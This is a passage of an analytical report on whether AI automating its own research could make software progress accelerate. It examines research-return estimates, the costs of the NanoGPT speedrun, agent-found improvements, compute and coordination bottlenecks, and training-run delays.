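Together, the estimates make it likely that r is higher for software than for the economy as a whole, but they do not establish that it is above 1. The chess and OpenAI estimates, which use the most direct measures of research effort, are both slightly below 1, while most of the estimates above 1 come from counting papers or authors.

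### How soon progress could be ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how quickly progress could accelerate if AI did all the research. Averaging the central estimates for the three fields gives a p of 1.40 and a b of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate then rises in proportion to A^0.39, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software would be improving at ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

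Chan and colleagues present this as what would happen if r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. But their result also depends on the difference between p and b, which the data give little information about. The ratio of p to b determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference determines how quickly, so two companies with the same r can accelerate at very different speeds.

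p and b are hard to measure separately because research effort and technology have usually grown together. Erdil and colleagues find that the two series move so closely together in the US data that 67 years of observations are only about as informative as three for this purpose. A p of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and even made each other more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than p or b alone.

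The table keeps r at Chan and colleagues' value but lowers both exponents.

| p | b | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 4,000-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months | 1,000,000-fold |

With p at 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes more than twice as long, although r has not changed. This would still be very fast by any historical standard. The speed-up could also come sooner, because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out the one-off jump in research effort that full automation might bring. If that jump cut the first doubling from 4.5 months to one, which is within Forethought's rough guess of a month or two, every time in the table would shrink in proportion, and 37 months would become about eight.

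The size of a jump is uncertain, since the research equation sets no limit on how many people or machines can usefully work at once. With p at 0.6, the equation implies that a million times as much research effort would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast, even if some experiments had to wait for the results of others. Economists developed the equation for research efforts that grow by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold for increases this large.

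The last column is a more serious problem for the forecast than the delay. The 700-fold gain in training efficiency since 2019 took seven years, and companies were adding computing power throughout. A further 370-fold gain on fixed chips would be remarkable but not far outside what has already happened. A million-fold gain would be far outside it, and r would have to stay near 1.4 the whole way. The more the software has to improve before progress becomes ten times as fast, the more likely r is to drop below 1 first.

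## Whether improvements that cost almost nothing are a different kind of growth

Some software improvements take a programmer a few days, need little computing to test and start working as soon as a company installs them. Growth from such improvements may seem different in kind from growth that firms have to pay for. Comparing them with an ordinary industrial improvement shows what is unusual about them.

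### A better lathe and better code

Suppose a toolmaker designs a lathe that cuts metal parts in half the time. The toolmaker has to pay engineers and build prototypes. Every workshop then has to buy the new lathe, and if lathes last twenty years, only about a twentieth of workshops will switch each year. Better lathes help make the next generation of lathes, which contain parts cut on lathes, but cutting metal is a small part of designing a lathe.

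Suppose an AI company finds a change to its code that halves the cost of running a model. Finding it may also have taken months, but the company already owns the machines that will use it. Once it copies the code to them, chips that ran 1,000 AI workers can run 2,000. If those workers do research, the company has doubled its AI research staff without hiring anyone or buying a chip. Chan and colleagues emphasise that a company can use better AI for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to arrive because of manufacturing and construction.

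The design of a lathe can be copied as easily as software, but each copy requires building a new machine, while software runs on chips that are already there. Some software improvements also require making something new. A cheaper way of running a model works on the models a company already has, but a better training method has no effect until the company trains a new one.

### What cheap improvements have cost

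The best records of the size and cost of improvements come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, a 33-fold speed-up. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of work, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

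| Period | Speed-up | Labour | Labour per 1 per cent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to about January 2025 | about 14-fold | $50,000 | $200 |
| About January 2025 to April 2026 | about 2.3-fold | $200,000 | $2,500 |

Even at the later price, doubling the speed again would take about 70 gains of 1 per cent and cost roughly $170,000, just over half a year's pay for the junior researcher whose salary METR uses for its wage figure. Computing added little to the cost, since two of the most active contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on it.

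But the early gains took little work mostly because contestants were importing methods that other researchers had developed. METR finds that an original change takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent gain as a borrowed one. The later figure is also probably too low, because METR's total leaves out about 500 hours that one contestant reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year.

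AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can find some improvements without taking up a researcher's time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, collect several examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small model on a single chip. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, sped up one of the basic calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule computing work, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

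These gains are real but modest. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast better algorithms raise efficiency. The estimates for pretraining, the main stage of training, range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to threefold. The highest estimate for everything that goes into a model is tenfold a year. Karpathy's 11 per cent amounts to about five weeks of ordinary progress at threefold a year, or about three months at 1.5-fold. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent speed-up applies to only one calculation. If that calculation took 5 per cent of the computing in a training run, the speed-up would save 0.9 per cent of the run's computing.

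Agents have also struggled to improve code that people have long worked on. METR gave each agent up to $10,000 to beat a NanoGPT speed record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. People would have achieved the same gains for roughly $2,500 and $3,750. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no gains that held up in a second test. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would be much cheaper but would probably not find much more. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

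The help that agents give researchers is not free either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At METR's wage, that would pay for 16 hours of human work.

### Why a low price is not enough

An improvement that only helps production has a level effect, whatever it cost to find. The programmer Simon Willison links to a change that made Liquid, software used by the online-shop company Shopify, 53 per cent faster. If running Liquid accounted for 2 per cent of Shopify's costs, the change would save about 0.7 per cent of them. Shopify would keep almost all of that saving if someone found the change in an afternoon, and less if it took a team a year. Either way, costs would fall only once, and the faster Liquid wouldn't make the next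 improvement easier to find.

Improvements that help research are more promising, but the effort needed to find them still does not determine what kind of growth they produce. Suppose every improvement took a tenth as much research to find. For a company with human researchers, this would be the same as a constant tenfold research uplift, which has only a level effect. For a company where AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, every doubling of software efficiency would arrive sooner. But if each doubling had been taking a third longer than the previous one, that pattern would continue after the change.

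Progress can be far faster when improvements cost almost nothing. But whether it accelerates still depends on whether r, the returns to research, exceeds 1, and the initial cost of an improvement does not affect r.

The size of an improvement matters more here than how much it costs. If Google had used its extra 0.7 per cent of computing to run 0.7 per cent more AI researchers, research would have gone 0.4 per cent faster, assuming p (the gain from more simultaneous effort) is 0.6. Halving the computing needed to run each researcher would have made it 52 per cent faster. Chan and colleagues point out that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it would do.

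### An improved part that stops mattering

A feedback loop that is strong enough to accelerate progress may later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe two reasons why the acceleration could be temporary.

One is that AI may improve only some parts of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary jobs whose computing costs add up. Then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of a job that AI cannot improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of a job that it can. Each fraction is a cost. If the job AI cannot improve takes 5 per cent of the computing at the start, 1/A is 0.05 + 0.95, so A is 1. Once AI has cut the cost of the other job from 0.95 to 0.05, 1/A is 0.10 and A is 10. Even if AI made that job free, A could never exceed 20.

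The table shows the pace of progress along the way. It assumes that AI does all the research on the job it can improve and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. It also assumes that r is 1.5, with p at 0.6 and b, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, at 0.4.

| Computing for the job AI improves | Computing for the other job | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 100) |
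|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| 35 | 5 | 2.5 | 107 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7 | 15 |

If AI could improve both jobs, an r of 1.5 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Because it can improve only one, progress speeds up by only 7 per cent before it starts to slow. With these numbers, progress accelerates only while the job AI improves takes more than (1+b)/(1+p), or seven eighths, of the computing, and each improvement reduces that share. Training still becomes more than ten times as efficient during the acceleration, so a temporary acceleration can produce a large gain. The acceleration would resume if AI became able to improve the other job.

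### A part near its ceiling

The other reason is that some things can improve only up to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses 50 per cent of its chips' capacity. Researchers can at most double that. If each improvement removed half of the remaining waste, use would rise from 50 to 75, then 87.5, then 93.8 per cent, which are successive gains of 50, 17 and 7 per cent.

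Training algorithms seem to have much more room, given the 700-fold gain since GPT-2. (That gain shows how much room there was in 2019. It is weaker evidence about how much is left.)

Post-training, the work companies do on a model after pretraining it, may have something like a ceiling. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to bring out abilities a pretrained model already has. These methods can be much cheaper than pretraining a new model, and they have produced large gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through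 a problem step by step before answering.

That progress was fast enough to show up in the trends. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. But these models need extra computing for reinforcement learning and for every answer they give, so not all of the gain was cheap. The gain also had a foreseeable limit, because reinforcement learning can grow 50-fold by rising from 1 to 50 per cent of a company's training computing, but after that it can only double without more chips. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast that growth in the length of tasks AI could complete would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of computing. That length was then growing about tenfold a year, compared with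 threefold before 2024.

By late 2026 there was another source of progress. OpenAI's pretraining scores had begun improving again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 they had improved a great deal. A series of spurts can therefore look like steady acceleration from outside if each one starts before the last fades. This spurt was not cheap, though. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the company attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

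### Easy and hard improvements

Most models of research describe technology with a single number, so an improvement that anyone could have found counts the same as a deep one of equal size. Cunningham and Shetty separate the two by comparing research to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree. Agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

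λ e^(−u−v) + (1−λ) e^(−u)

where λ is the share within the agents' reach, and u and v measure how much searching people and agents have done. Agents' work reduces only the part of the sum that contains v, so however long they search, the high apples remain.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 40 of them. A round of agent work costs $1,000 and finds 90 per cent of the reachable improvements that remain. A round of human work costs $10,000 and finds half of all the improvements that remain.

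| | Cost | Improvements found | Found per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, first round | $1,000 | 36 | 36 |
| Agents, second round | $1,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Agents, third round | $1,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People, after two rounds by agents | $10,000 | 30 | 3.0 |

The company should run the agents twice and then go back to people. The two runs cost $2,000 and save about $7,000 of human work. After that, people again find half of what remains in each round, as they would have without agents. So each generation of agents produces a one-time gain, or level effect, and the next jump requires more capable agents.

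In the apple-picking model, an agent that can do a week of a researcher's work for a few hundred dollars can't do a year of research if a company runs it fifty times. The later runs look for the same low apples as the earlier ones. METR's results on NanoGPT fit this pattern. The agents made most of their gains from small adjustments, such as changing how long each stage of training lasts. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". By contrast, people working on the contest invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training. Muon cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters.

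The upper limit of agents' reach is much less clear. Cunningham and Shetty put it, as of March 2026, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. METR measures reach by the budget at which people and agents would make equal progress. For its two best agents on NanoGPT, those budgets were $2,300 and $3,300, or two to three days of work. They rise to $9,400 and $14,400 if a 1 per cent gain costs people $10,000 instead of $2,500. The result is also biased downwards because agents had already contributed to the record that METR used as its starting point.

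The model leaves out the possibility that agents help people reach the high apples faster. It also treats the tree as fixed, although Cunningham and Shetty accept that human discoveries create new openings for agents. For example, a new training method like Muon has settings that need tuning.

### Whether the supply runs out

To turn the model into one of self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let agents reach higher as the number of improvements grows. Suppose that each extra unit of height brings three new improvements within reach, and that each improvement raises the agents' reach by half a unit. A rise of one unit then leads to a rise of 1.5, followed by 2.25, and so on without any help from people. If each unit of height held only one improvement, the rises would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the agents would soon stop. The condition is

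improvements per unit of height × gain in reach per improvement > 1

Self-sustaining progress requires enough improvements at every level of difficulty the agents pass through, so a level with too few can end the process even if there are plenty beyond it. A large stock of easy improvements is therefore a doubtful guide to the future, because continued progress depends on how many there are at the next level.

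In the NanoGPT contest, improvements have not obviously become scarcer. As the training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5, a 1 per cent gain kept taking about 16 hours of work. Taken literally, this means that b is close to zero, which would put r far above 1. METR doubts that the hours needed would stay this stable over a wider range. Contestants told METR that new ideas were getting harder to find, but their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. The hour estimates are also rough, partly because METR had a language model estimate most of them from the code.

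Public evidence from other problems is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026. It found that security flaws were being discovered much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but it found no dramatic change in the discovery of ways to make programs more efficient. AI companies may be finding such improvements and keeping them secret.

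Evidence from the companies since then suggests that agents are reaching higher branches in the apple-picking model, though not yet the highest. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core pretraining ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said that the main idea had come from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. At Anthropic, METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. METR also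 concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Mathematics shows how quickly this can change. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, that about six hundred remained, and that people were still making slow progress on one or two. Later in 2026, Pachocki writes, an upgraded OpenAI model began answering a series of long-standing questions. Apparently, a modest improvement had brought many more problems within its reach. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining as soon as 2027, because simple ideas there have often gone unnoticed for years. That is a reasonable argument for expecting another spurt. But a computer can check a proof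 cheaply, whereas an idea for pretraining may look good in a small model and fail in a large one, so even if simple ideas are abundant, finding the ones that work might be expensive.

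## Compute and time as limits on automated research

Testing a research idea takes chips and time as well as thought. If AI did all the thinking, a company could have millions of researchers, but they would have to share the company's existing chips, and some of their tests would still take months.

### Three uses for the same chips

AI companies use their research computing in three ways. Experimental compute is for testing ideas, mostly on models that the company never releases. Inference compute is for running finished models, including any that work as AI researchers. Training compute is for the final runs that produce the models a company sells. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments took the other 90 per cent.

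Automated researchers used very little of that budget, but their share is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for its present size.

The three uses compete for the same compute. Software that lets AI researchers run on less compute gives a company more of them, but no extra experiments. The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, that r (the returns to research) exceeds 1, doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

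Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can cope better than most fields, because agents can try a change, see whether it helps and learn from the result. But each attempt uses computing power, so the supply of chips partly limits how far this can make up for scarce data.

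### What unlimited researchers would add

Speeding up some steps of research leaves the slow steps in charge, much as bottleneck tasks do in the production of goods. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much this matters for a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of

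(1 / (1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. With s at one third and σ at one half, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, and the rest need microscopes, buildings and other equipment, the factor is 1.44.

The formula assumes that the laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that are still slow. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips cannot do that. The table shows what such a company would gain from unlimited free research labour if a third of its research spending had gone to researchers and two thirds to computing, the weights that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. The last column assumes that p, the gain from more simultaneous effort, is 0.6.

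| σ between labour and compute | Research effort | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times | 8.9 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Spending the researchers' old wages on chips would raise research effort by another 50% in each of the middle rows. With or without that spending, research effort has a ceiling as long as σ is below one, however many AI researchers the company runs, so automating research produces a level effect.

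Benjamin Jones thinks σ is around one half in a typical field. His main evidence is an earlier study, with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, of how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study is only indirect evidence about AI, because it compares people with other people. Jones also points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It was a radical advance on one step of drug design, but on its own it has not made the whole process much faster.

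For this reason, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With σ at one half, infinitely capable AI that automated a quarter of researchers' remaining tasks could speed up progress at most fourfold. If it automated 90 per cent of them, the limit would be 225-fold. Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in particle physics and drug development.

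AI research is software work, but companies' spending on experiments makes it look more like an experimental science. Better software makes an AI experiment of a given size cheaper, while advances in particle physics don't do the same for accelerators. How much this advantage helps depends on whether AI experiments have to keep getting bigger.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of computing used for research.

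The method relies on changes in prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so companies had a reason to use more of it per researcher. The more strongly they responded, the higher σ must be:

rise in compute per researcher ≈ σ × fall in the relative price of compute

with both changes measured on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

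In an alternative model, the frontier-experiments model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's best models. The number of such experiments is research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run, so for a given amount of research compute, it falls as frontier models grow. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

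The same behaviour can imply two different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Since 100 is ten squared, σ appears to be 2. But if the company's frontier models have also become 100 times as large, each frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much relative to pay, and the company runs as many per researcher as before. It has not replaced any experiments with researchers, so σ appears to be zero.

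The difference decides whether software alone could sustain acceleration. In the notation used earlier, where b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for research on fixed chips:

- If σ is above one, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly one, r times labour's weight in research must exceed 1. With that weight at one third, r must exceed 3.
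- If σ is below one, compute eventually caps research effort, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative b fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

They repeat both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments |
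|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is true of the frontier-experiments column, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one and 2.58 is above it. The standard error is about 0.1, so 0.89 is also too close to one to tell which condition applies. Even the model that supports acceleration therefore does so only with some measures of computing costs.

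The estimates for frontier experiments are more consistent, but they rest on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that final runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing would put research compute nearer nine times training compute, though the two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates. But if the true ratio changed over the years, so did the number of frontier-sized experiments, which Whitfill and Wu in effect hold constant. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

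One argument for the frontier-experiments model is that if only total compute mattered, accounting for the size of frontier models should not change σ, yet it changes σ greatly. This would be persuasive with better data, but research compute is calculated here by dividing training compute by three, so the calculation uses almost the same numbers to measure what companies did and to explain why they did it.

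Better evidence would have to come from an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. If doubling the labour alone helps nearly as much as doubling both, labour can replace compute. To decide between the two models, the experiment would also have to vary the size of the AI model the teams are trying to improve. If a team working on an AI model ten times as large needed ten times the compute to make the same progress, that would support the frontier-experiments model, while needing no extra compute would support the other one.

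Such an experiment would be expensive, though Cunningham and colleagues suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, but this would measure only what they believe.

AI researchers might also get around the problem by learning more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size were reliable, a company could run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage leaves their conditions unchanged. To change them, the researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

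### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on whether ideas help small and large models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important ideas of the past decade did not. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

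The researchers first trained small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements cut the computing needed by less than half, and all of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains measured separately would have given 21.7, so that method exaggerates progress. Published estimates for better data and other changes the researchers did not test bring the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

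Much of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage in the experiments grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017 and more than 350-fold at those of 2023. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data contributed a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain the researchers can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

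Between 2017 and 2023, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than quadrupled because companies trained larger models. Anyone who measures progress against the LSTM counts this as better software. Gundlach and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using the example of a single recent design that a company trains with more computing power every year. The design's efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

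If a company's computing stopped growing, it would keep the efficiency it already had, but further gains from larger training runs would end immediately. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that past estimates of r are too high for research on fixed chips. If half of the measured growth in software efficiency came from larger training runs, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, well below the threshold.

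Large-scale gains are also harder to discover. An idea that would greatly improve a frontier model may look mediocre in a small test, or even make a small model worse. This supports the frontier-experiments model. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage by comparing trends across several model sizes, none above 29 million parameters, when developers now train models with up to a trillion. Several small experiments can therefore reveal more than one, at least for someone who already knows which idea to test.

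The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, because a slightly different trend in the small models would produce a very different advantage at the scale of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM results, and their study leaves out reasoning models and the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of the problem. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

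capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips. If AI research worked like this, even a very large automated workforce would soon run out of useful things to discover.

One reply to the argument that computing limits automated research is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more computing every year. Companies had little reason to perfect methods for a scale they would soon exceed. If chips became scarce, people or AI could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

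The NanoGPT contest gives this reply some support. Contestants worked with a small model and few chips throughout, and they still roughly doubled its training speed each year after the early gains from borrowed methods. The 76-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues find for small models is only about 1.5-fold a year. This comparison slightly overstates the contest's advantage, because contestants could also gain speed by using their chips better. Still, people seem to make faster progress at small scale when they aim for it. It is unknown whether the same would happen at a company with a large but fixed stock of chips.

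### Dividing the work among many researchers

Even with enough computing, a million AI researchers may not find a million useful things to do at once. A factory can double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work only make the same discovery twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this into a model of research:

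usable research effort = the smaller of raw effort and the capacity to divide and coordinate it

If a company has 1,000 AI researchers but can find separate, useful work for only 200, its usable effort is that of 200 researchers, and hiring another 1,000 doesn't increase it. Better tools can raise this limit. In a robot factory, for example, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at the same time instead of taking turns on the production line.

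The research equation used earlier has no such limit, which Trammell finds implausible, since no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the capacity to coordinate improves:

- If it grows at least as fast as raw research effort, the limit never matters and the usual condition for acceleration applies.
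- If it grows more slowly than raw effort but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, progress still accelerates, only less quickly.
- If it grows just fast enough to keep progress steady, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot make it keep rising.

The earlier example, in which r is 1.5 and software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, gives rough figures for these cases. If each 1 per cent improvement in software raises coordinating capacity by 1 per cent, the first ten doublings take 26 months. If it raises capacity by 0.8 per cent and the limit applies from the start, they take 36 months. At two thirds of a per cent, they take 45 months and progress does not accelerate. Below two thirds, progress slows down.

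Historical estimates of r cannot show which case applies. Trammell thinks research has usually been limited by the number of researchers rather than by ways to coordinate them, so the limit on coordination would have had little effect on the data. An explosion on fixed inputs would still require an r of at least 1, but even an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

The capacity may jump when AI takes over, because new AI researchers can start with everything their colleagues know and can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. GPT-5.5's search on NanoGPT was repetitive, so extra copies might mostly have tried the same combinations of settings. Developers may be able to make future AI researchers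 more varied, and progress could also come from smarter researchers instead of more of them.

Trammell proposes a direct test in which ever larger groups of agents work on a problem such as NanoGPT for a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show where the limit lies, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise. Until someone runs this test, the model is a good reason to distrust forecasts of sudden thousandfold speed-ups, but it does not provide an alternative forecast.

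### Training runs that take months

Some research steps have to happen in order. A training run is a long series of small adjustments to a model, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips let a company do more runs at the same time, but Trammell notes that shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose a new generation of AI requires nine months of research followed by a three-month run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a generation takes 3.9 months instead of 12, so progress is about three times as fast. Even instant research would make progress only four times as fast, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

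Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, without pretraining a new one. They can also make finished models cheaper to run, which enlarges the AI workforce while the next training run is under way. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the delay post-training and more efficient training can avoid.

Training time has no fixed minimum, because a company can use efficiency gains to shorten a run. With a threefold gain, it can train a better model in the usual three months, train one as good as before in a single month, or split the gain between quality and speed. If software became 1,000 times as efficient and the company split the gain evenly, the run would shrink about 32-fold, from three months to three days, and produce a model that would once have taken 32 times as much computing as the original run.

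So far companies have mostly used years of large gains in training efficiency to build better models rather than to shorten training runs, and their largest runs still take months. They would have more reason to shorten runs if each new model also sped up the research for the next one.

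## How software, chips and the wider economy speed one another up

Assuming a fixed stock of chips helps to isolate what software can do, but in practice companies keep buying chips and chips keep improving. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model software, chips and the wider economy together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that a little automation across many areas can be enough for explosive growth.

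### A loop that human labour does not have

Today an economy can turn extra output into machines but not into more workers. Before about 1880, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, extra output also supported a larger population, which had more ideas. AI could restore this loop, because an economy can turn output into AI workers. Their supply is

AI labour = software efficiency × chip efficiency × money invested in chips

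where chip efficiency is the computing power that a dollar buys. Because the three factors multiply, a 10 per cent rise in each gives 33 per cent more AI labour. And AI labour can raise all three:

- In software research, it makes software more efficient, so the same chips do more work.
- In chip research, it increases the computing power that each dollar buys.
- In the rest of the economy, it raises output, either by producing goods and services or by finding better ways to produce them. Some of the extra output pays for more chips.

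An AI company with a fixed stock of chips has only the software loop.

### The condition for explosive growth

The share of human tasks that AI takes over in the production of goods and services is fY. The corresponding shares in software research, chip research and all other research are fS, fH and fA. In this example, AI labour rises by 1 per cent and tasks combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function.

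Labour has an exponent of about 0.6 in production, so output rises by 0.6 × fY per cent. The capital stock then catches up, which multiplies the gain by 1/0.6, to fY per cent. Investment in chips rises by the same percentage.

Research effort in software rises by fS per cent. Davidson and colleagues set r, the returns to research, at 1 for software, so software efficiency eventually rises by fS per cent too.

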